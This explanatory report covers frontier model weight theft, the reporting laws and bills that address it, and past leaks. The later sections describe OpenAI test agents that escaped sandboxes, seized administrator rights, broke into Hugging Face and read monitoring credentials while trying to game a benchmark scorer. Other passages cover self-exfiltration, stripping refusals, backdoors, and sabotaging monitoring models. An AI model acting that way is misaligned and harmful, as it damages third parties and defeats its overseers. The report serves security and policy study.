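# Theft and Leakage of Frontier AI Model Weights, and the Laws That Make Them Reportable

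## What are model weights, and how can they leave a developer's control?

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone with a full copy can run the model without the company that built it, which gives criminals, competitors and states a reason to steal the weights of the most capable models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require developers to report certain incidents involving weights to the authorities, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills with the same aim. These laws and bills differ on whether a theft is reportable when it happens or only once somebody has been hurt.

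### Numbers in a file

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units that pass signals to one another. A weight is the strength of a connection between two units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which the model makes mistakes on examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using methods such as fine-tuning (more training on narrower material) and rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

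Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which engineers save as a set of files. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Rounding each weight to half a byte shrinks the same model to about 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Anyone with access to the files can copy them like any other files, and the developer still has the originals after a thief takes a copy.

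In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND explained why the weights matter more to a thief than anything else a developer holds. They are the product of the data, computing power and research that went into the model, and anyone without them must supply all of that again. A thief who has them needs only the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network, and enough computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time of GPT-4.

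A developer usually has several sets of weights to protect, including some that the public has never used. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company's staff could use for six weeks before Anthropic announced it. The paper also points to "helpful-only" variants, which developers keep for testing and which lack the usual safety training or filters, so a thief would have no safeguards to remove.

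### Closed and open-weight models

A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights to itself. Customers type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (API). The model runs on machines operated by the developer or its cloud provider, so customers never hold the weights. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API without giving them the files.

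An open-weight model has weights that the developer has deliberately published for download. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its capability gap with the United States.

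Publication is irreversible because people can keep and share their own copies of the weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face or GitHub can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but this does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer cannot repair a fault in those copies either. It can update a closed model for every user by changing the files on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded a model can ignore the update.

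A leak puts a closed model in much the same position as an open-weight model, except that its developer did not choose to release it. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can test it with that in mind, and filter its training data or harden its safeguards beforehand. A company that never meant to publish may have relied on controls outside the model, such as filters on its servers and the power to close accounts, which do not apply to a leaked copy. The remaining safeguards are largely in the weights themselves, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that someone who has the weights could remove those safeguards.

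### The ways out

RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories, drawing partly on interviews with 32 experts. The methods range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. For reporting law, a more useful way to sort them is by who moves the files and whether that person was authorized to access them.

Outside intrusion is the most familiar way for weights to leave a developer's control. The attacker gets in through a software flaw, an exposed password or a tricked employee, then works towards a machine that holds the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already broken into a server that answers users' requests and can read the unencrypted weights there. Without physical access, the attacker cannot plug in a drive and must send the weights out over the network. This is harder than stealing customer records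 because part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so the attacker must keep a very large transfer going until it finishes.

An insider may skip most of those steps, because employees and contractors can have legitimate access to the files or to systems close to them. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else, particularly what the most capable states can do.

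Partners and licensees are harder to classify. A cloud provider may house the machines, and a customer may have a licence to run the model on its own hardware. Each extra copy gives attackers another target and may be less well protected than the original. A licensee who passes the files on was authorised to hold them, so only the handover is unauthorised.

Weights can be published by accident, without an attacker. An engineer might set the wrong permissions on a storage folder, or upload the wrong files to a public site, and strangers could then download them. It is debatable whether this counts as "exfiltration", because nobody broke in and the person who moved the data may have had permission to move data of that kind. The people who download the files are probably gaining unauthorised access, though a lawyer could dispute that if nothing on the page showed that the files were private.

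Self-exfiltration occurs when a model moves its own weights outside its developer's control. Developers increasingly use their models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and an agent that helps with AI research may need access to code, training systems and computing power. If it could also read its own weights and reach an outside server, it could copy them there. Delaney and colleagues treat this as a form of autonomous misbehaviour, while the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which they quote, includes "(self-)exfiltration" under insider threats.

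An agent's escape from a test environment is different from self-exfiltration, in which the model's weight files cross the environment's boundary. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how models under test at OpenAI hacked their way out in July 2026 and attacked another company. A model can do that while its weights stay where they are, since only its commands need to cross the boundary.

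### Access, modification and exfiltration

Legal texts on frontier AI tend to name three things that can happen to weights. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses typical wording: "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights". A single incident can involve one or more of these.

Access means that someone without permission has reached the weights. An intruder who opens the files, but whom the security team shuts out before any data leaves, has only had access. The term is less clear when an outsider gets into an internal chat tool and questions an unreleased model. Like a paying customer, that person has used the model but, on the ordinary meaning of the words, has not had access to its weights.

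Modification means changing the weights in place, without any copy leaving the developer's systems. An insider might retrain a model slightly so that it misbehaves when it encounters a certain phrase, and leave the altered version in service. The altered model puts the developer's own customers and staff at risk.

Exfiltration means that a copy of the model has left the developer's systems. Delaney and colleagues distinguish it from sabotage and from misuse inside the company because it takes the model entirely out of the developer's control. A developer can restore a modified model from a clean backup and shut out an intruder, but it has no comparable remedy for a copy on somebody else's machine.

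### Distillation, source code and stolen accounts

Much of the news in 2026 about stolen American AI concerned distillation rather than the theft of weights. Distillation means training a new model, the "student", on the answers of an existing one, the "teacher". It is a standard technique that developers use on their own models. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, fine-tuned other models on reasoning that its R1 model had produced. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's closed model without permission. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), this involves sending the model millions of requests through its API and keeping the replies.

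According to Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to Chinese labs. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, not obviously more than a busy customer might send. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued an advisory on the practice with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. MeriTalk reported that the agencies accused six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop added that the requests came through many accounts and platforms.

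Distillation does not require any weights to leave the developer's servers. It produces a different model, with its own weights, that imitates the original in the areas the distiller's questions covered. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded in an April 2026 memo that such copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The same article describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks, which suggests a break-in, but the passages of the memo that Axios quotes concern proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions). The word "steal" therefore does not show whether anyone has taken weights, and readers need details of the method to tell.

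Lawfare uses "model extraction" as another name for distillation, while RAND lists the two separately. In the stricter sense, extraction means working out a model's parameters from its answers. Someone who did that for a whole model would have its weights without accessing the files that store them. RAND's experts were very unsure how feasible AI-specific attacks of this kind are, or will become.

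Someone who steals the source code that defines and trains a model must still find the data and pay for the training run to get a working model. The code alone may reveal years of research, which a well-funded competitor would value. Code and architecture are also harder to keep secret than weights. More people need to know them, and an engineer can remember the main ideas of an architecture but could not memorize a trillion numbers.

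Someone who steals a customer's account or API key gets the same access to the model that the customer had. The developer's filters still apply, its logs still record the requests, and access ends when the developer cancels the key. A stolen employee account, however, may give the thief a way to reach the weights themselves.

### Two definitions in Congress

Two bills from the summer of 2026 take different approaches to what legally counts as a model weight. Obernolte's FRONTIER bill defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter in a frontier model (one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train) that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. This is close to an engineer's definition. It also covers biases, which are trained numbers that some textbooks distinguish from weights.

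The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, defines "model weights" by function, as the parameters, numerical values "or other internal artifacts" of a model that are "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model".

The two definitions differ on compressed copies. An intruder with terabytes to send has good reason to compress the files first, and this may change every number that training produced. Most courts would probably still consider the result a copy of the weights, but Obernolte's wording leaves a developer some room to argue otherwise, while Moran's "substantially reproduce" leaves almost none. Encryption keys are a less certain case. A thief who already has the encrypted files needs the key to use the model. A key is not a trained parameter, so its theft falls outside Obernolte's definition,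 though it might still be evidence of unauthorised access. The theft could count under Moran's definition if a key is an "internal artifact" of the model, but that reading is a stretch.

Moran's definition is narrower than Obernolte's in some respects. Obernolte's applies to each parameter individually, so a tenth of a model's files still counts as model weights. So does an adapter, a small file of extra trained numbers that changes a model's behaviour but does nothing without the main files. Neither meets Moran's definition, because neither is "sufficient" to run or reproduce a model. Moran's bill makes up for most of this by covering attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, which would catch many interrupted transfers. It also covers a model's own attempts to move weights "or related model artifacts" out of a testing environment. The bill doesn't define "related model artifacts"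 and uses the phrase only in the clause on what models do, so it might not cover a human who took the same artefacts.

Ordinary distillation seems to fall outside both definitions, because a model's answers are neither its parameters nor its internal artefacts, even if someone collects millions of them.

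## What can the holder of stolen weights do that a paying user cannot?

A paying user can query a model on terms that the developer sets and can change, whereas someone who holds the weights can run the model as they like, retrain it and give it away. How useful this is to a thief depends a good deal on their hardware and on which models anyone can already download for free.

### Running a copy

Large open-weight models give the best idea of what a thief would need to run a stolen model, because people who run them often publish their set-ups. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese university hospital that chose Kimi K2.6, a model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to run on a single server. The model's files take up 595 gigabytes, and the server's eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most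 AI computing) have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total.

Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, has 2.8 trillion parameters and fills 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July 2026, and that day the chipmaker AMD (2026) posted instructions for running it on eight GPUs. AMD tested the set-up on 1,319 school maths problems but made no claims about speed. A day later the cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on four machines with 32 older GPUs in total, which were not on the official list of suitable hardware. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) gives the price as $64 an hour. Each machine downloaded a full copy in about half an hour, and the model was ready for questions eleven minutes after launch. Both companies sell what they were testing and so had reason to make it look easy, but they gave enough detail for others to check.

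A year at $64 an hour comes to about $560,000. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) puts the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. That counts only the run that produces the finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs took about 23% of such spending at MiniMax and about 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. A thief gets the result of all this work without paying for the experiments that failed.

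The comparison makes the thief's position look slightly better than it is, because a small cluster can serve only a small number of people. Hyperstack's set-up could handle at most 49 requests at once, according to its log, with memory for about 140,000 tokens of text across all of them. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) for a full commercial service, according to the cloud company Northflank. Hyperstack's price was also for spare capacity, which the provider can take back when it needs it. A set-up like this would suit a criminal group or a research team, but not a company with millions of customers.

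Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money. Kimi K3 came with published instructions, and free software already supported it, whereas a closed model has no public instructions. Even if the thief can work out the architecture from the files, someone still has to write or adapt software to run the model, possibly on different chips from the developer's. Engineers who have run large models before could probably do this, but a lone amateur probably couldn't unless someone else published working code first.

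### Controls that depend on the developer

A developer that runs its own model can monitor what customers ask for. It can screen requests and answers with classifiers, which are separate models trained to spot forbidden material. It can also limit how fast an account sends requests, close the account, fix a safeguard that users have learned to bypass, or withdraw the model.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that developers of open-weight models permanently lose these options on release. Developers also permanently lose them for a stolen copy.

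A paying user can also evade some controls with a false name or a jailbreak, but the developer may notice and then close the account or fix the weakness. The user would then have to find another way around the controls, whereas the holder of a stolen copy has to get past a safeguard only once.

Someone with a private copy of a model can retry refused requests without the developer having any record of it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, and the testers got past this by trying the same tasks a few more times. A customer who does that with a closed model leaves a record of refused requests for the developer to find. Investigators who later want to know what somebody did with a private copy must first find the machine it ran on.

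### Retraining the copy

Post-training builds a model's refusals into the same weights that store its other abilities, so a thief can change them with more training. AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible for someone with the weights. Reversing it costs little compared with the original training, because the thief starts with a finished model and only needs to change how it responds.

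Developers do much the same to their own models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models that companies use internally, lists several such variants, including helpful-only versions and versions deliberately trained on dangerous material, such as biological data, to find out how much harm a model could do after release. OpenAI also offers vetted security professionals GPT-5.4 Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra hacking ability and fewer restrictions. Stealing one of these variants would save a thief work, but someone who stole the ordinary version could try to make something similar.

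Giving a model new abilities takes more work than removing its refusals, but further training can still improve an existing model. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which improved on its predecessor in coding and cyber skills. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". A thief could therefore improve a stolen model in the same way, but Z.ai has the staff, data and computing power of an AI developer. A foreign laboratory might match those resources, but few criminal groups could.

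Retraining can also add behaviour that a user would not expect. Researchers already build "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave in a particular way, to study that behaviour. Some deliberately underperform on tests, and others only pretend to share their developer's aims. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret passphrase, so that it could recognise a stolen copy. A thief could use the same method to make a copy write insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears, then publish it as a free model. Ordinary tests would probably not protect the people who downloaded it, because the testers would not know what to type.

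### Tampering with the original

When customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, they change only their own version, but someone who alters the main weight files changes the model for everyone who uses it.

The risk is greater with models that companies use internally. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that companies use some of their models for AI research and others to detect unusual activity or monitor other models. If an attacker retrained a monitoring model to ignore one kind of behaviour, the company could miss that behaviour wherever it relied on the model. A tampered research model might introduce faults into the code or training data for its successors, and those faults could remain after the company stopped using the model.

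Theft has had more attention than tampering. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights covered only theft, copying and mimicry, and excluded model integrity. But in *AI Security Priorities*, the item experts ranked most important was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

Tampering is probably easier to detect in a finished model than in one still in training. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a model's weights are fixed in service but change continually during training. A developer can compare the files in service with a clean copy, and any difference is suspicious. During training there is no correct version to compare them with, so a malicious change could look like an ordinary result of training.

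### Compressed, fine-tuned and merged copies

The holder of stolen weights can make many new models from them. They can compress the model to fit cheaper hardware, fine-tune it for a particular job, or merge it with another model, for instance by averaging the weights of two models with the same layout. Anyone who has one of these derivative models can modify it again in the same ways.

These derivatives are hard to trace. An exact copy of a file has the same checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, so a hosting site can search for it automatically. Changing even one weight changes the checksum, and compression or fine-tuning can change billions. An investigator might still find similarities between two models' weights, but would need the suspect's files, which a private operator is unlikely to hand over.

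An outside investigator can only query the suspect model, and its answers may mislead. Denain and Wu mention tests in which Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Anthropic's Claude. Z.ai may have trained the model on Claude's answers, but the behaviour could equally come from AI-written text on the web, and Denain and Wu treat it as weak evidence. Stolen weights could also explain such behaviour, and the behaviour alone could not show which explanation was right.

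A copy also helps an attacker study the original while it is still in service. A customer sees only the model's answers, but someone with the weights can measure how each change to a prompt affects the calculations inside the model, which makes the search for a jailbreak more systematic. The attacker can search in private and send the developer's service only the prompts that worked on the copy. Some will fail, because the developer may have filters outside the model or may have updated it since the theft. But the developer won't have seen the attempts that failed on the copy, which might have served as a warning.

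Banerjee suggests that if a company had trained a model on its internal documents, a thief could get trade secrets out of it by asking. An ordinary customer would not have that chance, because developers have a reason to keep such models from the public.

### What a thief still lacks

Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* describes the weights as the centre of a system that may also include an interface, tools, and ways of making the model work longer on a hard question. A thief who takes only the weights has to build the rest or get it elsewhere. This is not much of a problem for a chatbot, since free software provides most of what is needed. But a developer's best results on long tasks may depend more on its private tools, so a stolen copy could perform noticeably worse than the original on those tasks.

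A thief also has no obvious way to make money from a stolen model in public. Banerjee argues that a thief could not compete with the developer on price because they would lack chips and economies of scale. The figures for Kimi K3 support this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives Moonshot's own price as $15 per million output tokens. At that price, someone renting Hyperstack's cluster would need to sell more than four million output tokens an hour to cover the rent, or fewer if they also charged for input. A public service built on a stolen model would also show the developer where its weights had gone.

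A stolen copy starts to lose value immediately because the developer keeps improving the original and rivals catch up, so a thief who planned to sell it would have to act quickly. In a later report on algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind better models, RAND cites an estimate that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, matching a model that cost $400 million in computing to train would cost about $50 million two years later.

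The stolen copy is still at least as capable as it was on the day of the theft. If it can help somebody make a biological weapon, it will still be able to in two years, even if better models exist by then. The danger falls only if defences improve, or if so many other people can do the same thing that one more copy hardly matters. Vendors can fix software vulnerabilities within weeks, at least on machines whose owners install updates. Biological defences take much longer to develop, so a stolen model's age is less reassuring when the threat is biological.

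### How much does a theft add to what is already free?

How much danger a stolen model adds depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. If criminals can download something nearly as good, the stolen model may add little. Banerjee makes a similar point about what a stolen model would be worth to a buyer, in an essay that Banerjee says was written hastily.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Between January and late May 2026, the gap between the two dates averaged four months. The test was lenient, because an open model passed if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to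 six months.

Government testers have measured the gap on particular models. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, both tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds results from the autumn, including one for GLM-5.3.

| Source | What it measured | Open models' lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
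| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Overall capabilities | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cyber capabilities | About 4 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, on GLM-5.3 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

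It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figures for the gap in cyber skills fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's overall figure rose slightly from the three-month average it had recorded up to October 2025. On some tests the gap has nearly gone. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that Kimi K3 ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office-style work.

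Epoch AI gives two reasons to think the real gap is wider than its average. The first is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests, compared with 4–6 months on public ones. The second is that developers of closed models do not always release their best ones, so the comparison leaves out some of the models a thief would most want. Even among released models, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American ones.

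A criminal has little financial reason to prefer a stolen model. AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost roughly $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open models can already be used to do damage at these prices. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had worked backwards from Firefox's published security fixes to build working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Open models' safeguards aren't much of an obstacle either. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison.

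So a theft probably adds little to most ordinary misuse, and the case for worrying about it rests on the newest capabilities. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat them. If Epoch AI counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, that model was level with the closed models of early 2026, before those jumps. In that case, someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had at least four months with abilities that no open model could offer.

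The theft of an unreleased model could take away even more of that time, since defenders outside the company may not know the model exists. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that developers protect their riskiest internal models better than the ones they sell, because the most capable and dangerous models are probably internal and get little outside scrutiny. Banerjee thinks unreleased models are the most valuable to steal if they speed up AI research.

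Supporters of open models reply that defenders can use them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article answered that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The supporters' argument applies less well to theft, even if it is right about open models. Publication gives everyone the model at once, but if a thief keeps quiet, only the thief, the developer and any customers the developer has given access can use it.

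### Who is harmed

A theft can harm the developer, the country it works in, and the public, and it may do serious harm to one of them and almost none to the others. Trade secret law mainly protects the developer, export controls protect national advantage, and the new frontier AI laws are mainly about public safety.

Most thieves would have to pay for chips and could not advertise the stolen model, so Jain and colleagues go too far when they write that a competitor could serve it at negligible extra cost and wipe out the developer's advantage entirely. Their claim is closer to the truth for a rival that already owns large data centres and is out of reach of the developer's lawyers. Such a rival might never sell the model. It could use the copy to produce as much training material for its own models as it liked, without the thousands of fake accounts that distillation now seems to involve.

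National advantage depends more on what the thief can do with the model in private. In Banerjee's example, a lagging country steals a model that makes AI research five times faster and uses it to catch up. The country would still need enough chips for the research, and Brundage expects American export controls to keep Chinese developers behind, at least while the controls last. A state that stole a model for this purpose would have good reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would help rivals and expose the theft. The country that lost the model could suffer serious damage even if the model never harmed a member of the public.

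A thief who wanted neither money nor an advantage might pose the greatest danger to public safety. Banerjee mentions activists who would publish a model because they believe AI should be open, but rates this as very unlikely. Publication would let any criminal with the necessary hardware run the model. The most dangerous weights may also have little commercial value. A developer that trains a model on biological data to see how much harm it could do does not intend to sell it, and might lose hardly any revenue if someone stole it.

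A developer's own losses are a poor guide to how much others should worry. Brundage points out that if the public never hears about a break-in, it could harm the company's users and national security while the company loses neither money nor reputation.

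## Which thefts and leaks of weights are on record?

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, states that as of December 2025 there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". This makes more sense if it covers only general-purpose AI, the report's subject, because an intruder took an image model from NovelAI, a small company, in 2022. Two language models had also leaked by December 2025, but in both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders.

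OpenAI disclosed two breaches in 2026, neither of them a confirmed theft of weights. In the more serious one, the company's own AI agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, and it is unclear from OpenAI's reports whether the agents could reach any weights. These disclosures cover only one company, so they don't rule out thefts elsewhere that year.

### Three older leaks

On 6 October 2022 an intruder got into the GitHub account and other code repositories of NovelAI, which sold subscriptions to a story-writing tool and, from 3 October, to an anime image generator. The company's announcement mentioned software and source code, but the files that people were soon sharing online also included the weights of the image models. NovelAI had fine-tuned those models from Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so free software needed only small changes to run them.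 Hobbyists merged the leaked weights with other models. Anything V3, a popular anime model from that winter, is widely thought to descend from them, although its anonymous maker published little about it. NovelAI stayed in business and trained new models.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Somebody also proposed adding a download link to Meta's GitHub page for the model. Meta sent takedown notices to sites with copies but kept supplying approved researchers. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. A month later Meta published the next version,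 Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Derivatives of LLaMA appeared quickly. Ten days after the leak, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, which they had made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model for less than $600. Vicuna, from researchers at Berkeley and other universities, followed at the end of March. The leak only partly explains these models, since university teams could get the weights from Meta, but it let more people use them. The Vicuna team published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users needed their own copy of LLaMA to rebuild the model, and after the leak anyone could find one.

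The third leak involved Mistral, a French developer. On 28 January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model named "miqu" to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of one of Mistral's closed models. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mensch described the files as a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Mistral left the files up, and Mensch suggested on the download page that the uploader might credit the company. Users converted the files back into a format they could train further and merged them with other models. One merged model, Midnight Miqu, became popular for writing fiction.

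Only NovelAI's leak began with a break-in. The other two show the risk of giving copies to licensees, even those who agree to conditions.

None of the three models would count as a frontier model under the new American laws. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per training token. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/180 of the laws' threshold of 10^26. Miqu was about the same size, and NovelAI's image models were far smaller.

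### Two breaches at OpenAI

The first breach of 2026 came in May, when attackers compromised TanStack, an open-source library that many programmers use, and through it two OpenAI employees' devices. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026), the attackers took a limited set of credentials from code repositories. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that they had compromised its intellectual property.

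The second breach began while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It ran them as tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The agents' commands ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct access to the internet. But the agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted and that could reach the internet.

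OpenAI's agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring, mostly during training runs. The main dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator rights over Artifactory |
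| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks Artifactory out; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
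| 19 July | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, and OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and then tells the public |

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

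Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked on the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their three investigators found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

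The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's site. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator or similar access across several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories and harvested credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events.

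The agents did all of this to cheat on a test. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been looking for ExploitGym's solutions, but METR concluded that they spent most of their effort searching Hugging Face for clues about how an automatic scorer worked. The agents could already work out the hidden codes but expected the scorer to reject any code obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

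### The secrets inside OpenAI

Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, but agents kept working on OpenAI's own network for another six days, and this later activity matters more for the security of weights. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts. At 14:43, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to other systems) from the service where the company kept them. These included Artifactory's master key and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool.

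Just before 16:00, the agents broke out of Artifactory's container and took control of the machine it ran on. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert and nearly three hours after the agents read the secrets.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test that day of another internal model, from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release. The model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. An intruder who found the same material could have done this too.

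### Did the agents reach any weights?

OpenAI has not reported that its agents opened or copied any weights, but neither its technical report nor the accompanying blog post rules this out. The company said the incident did not affect customer data or the function and availability of its products, but that statement does not mention weights.

OpenAI mentions weights mainly in its account of the clean-up. By 23 July it had shut down the work that used the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version. It also moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was further controlling access to weights. These steps are not evidence that OpenAI suspected a theft, because it might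 have done much of this to stop its researchers from running a model that had misbehaved, and new keys are a sensible precaution after losing 956 secrets.

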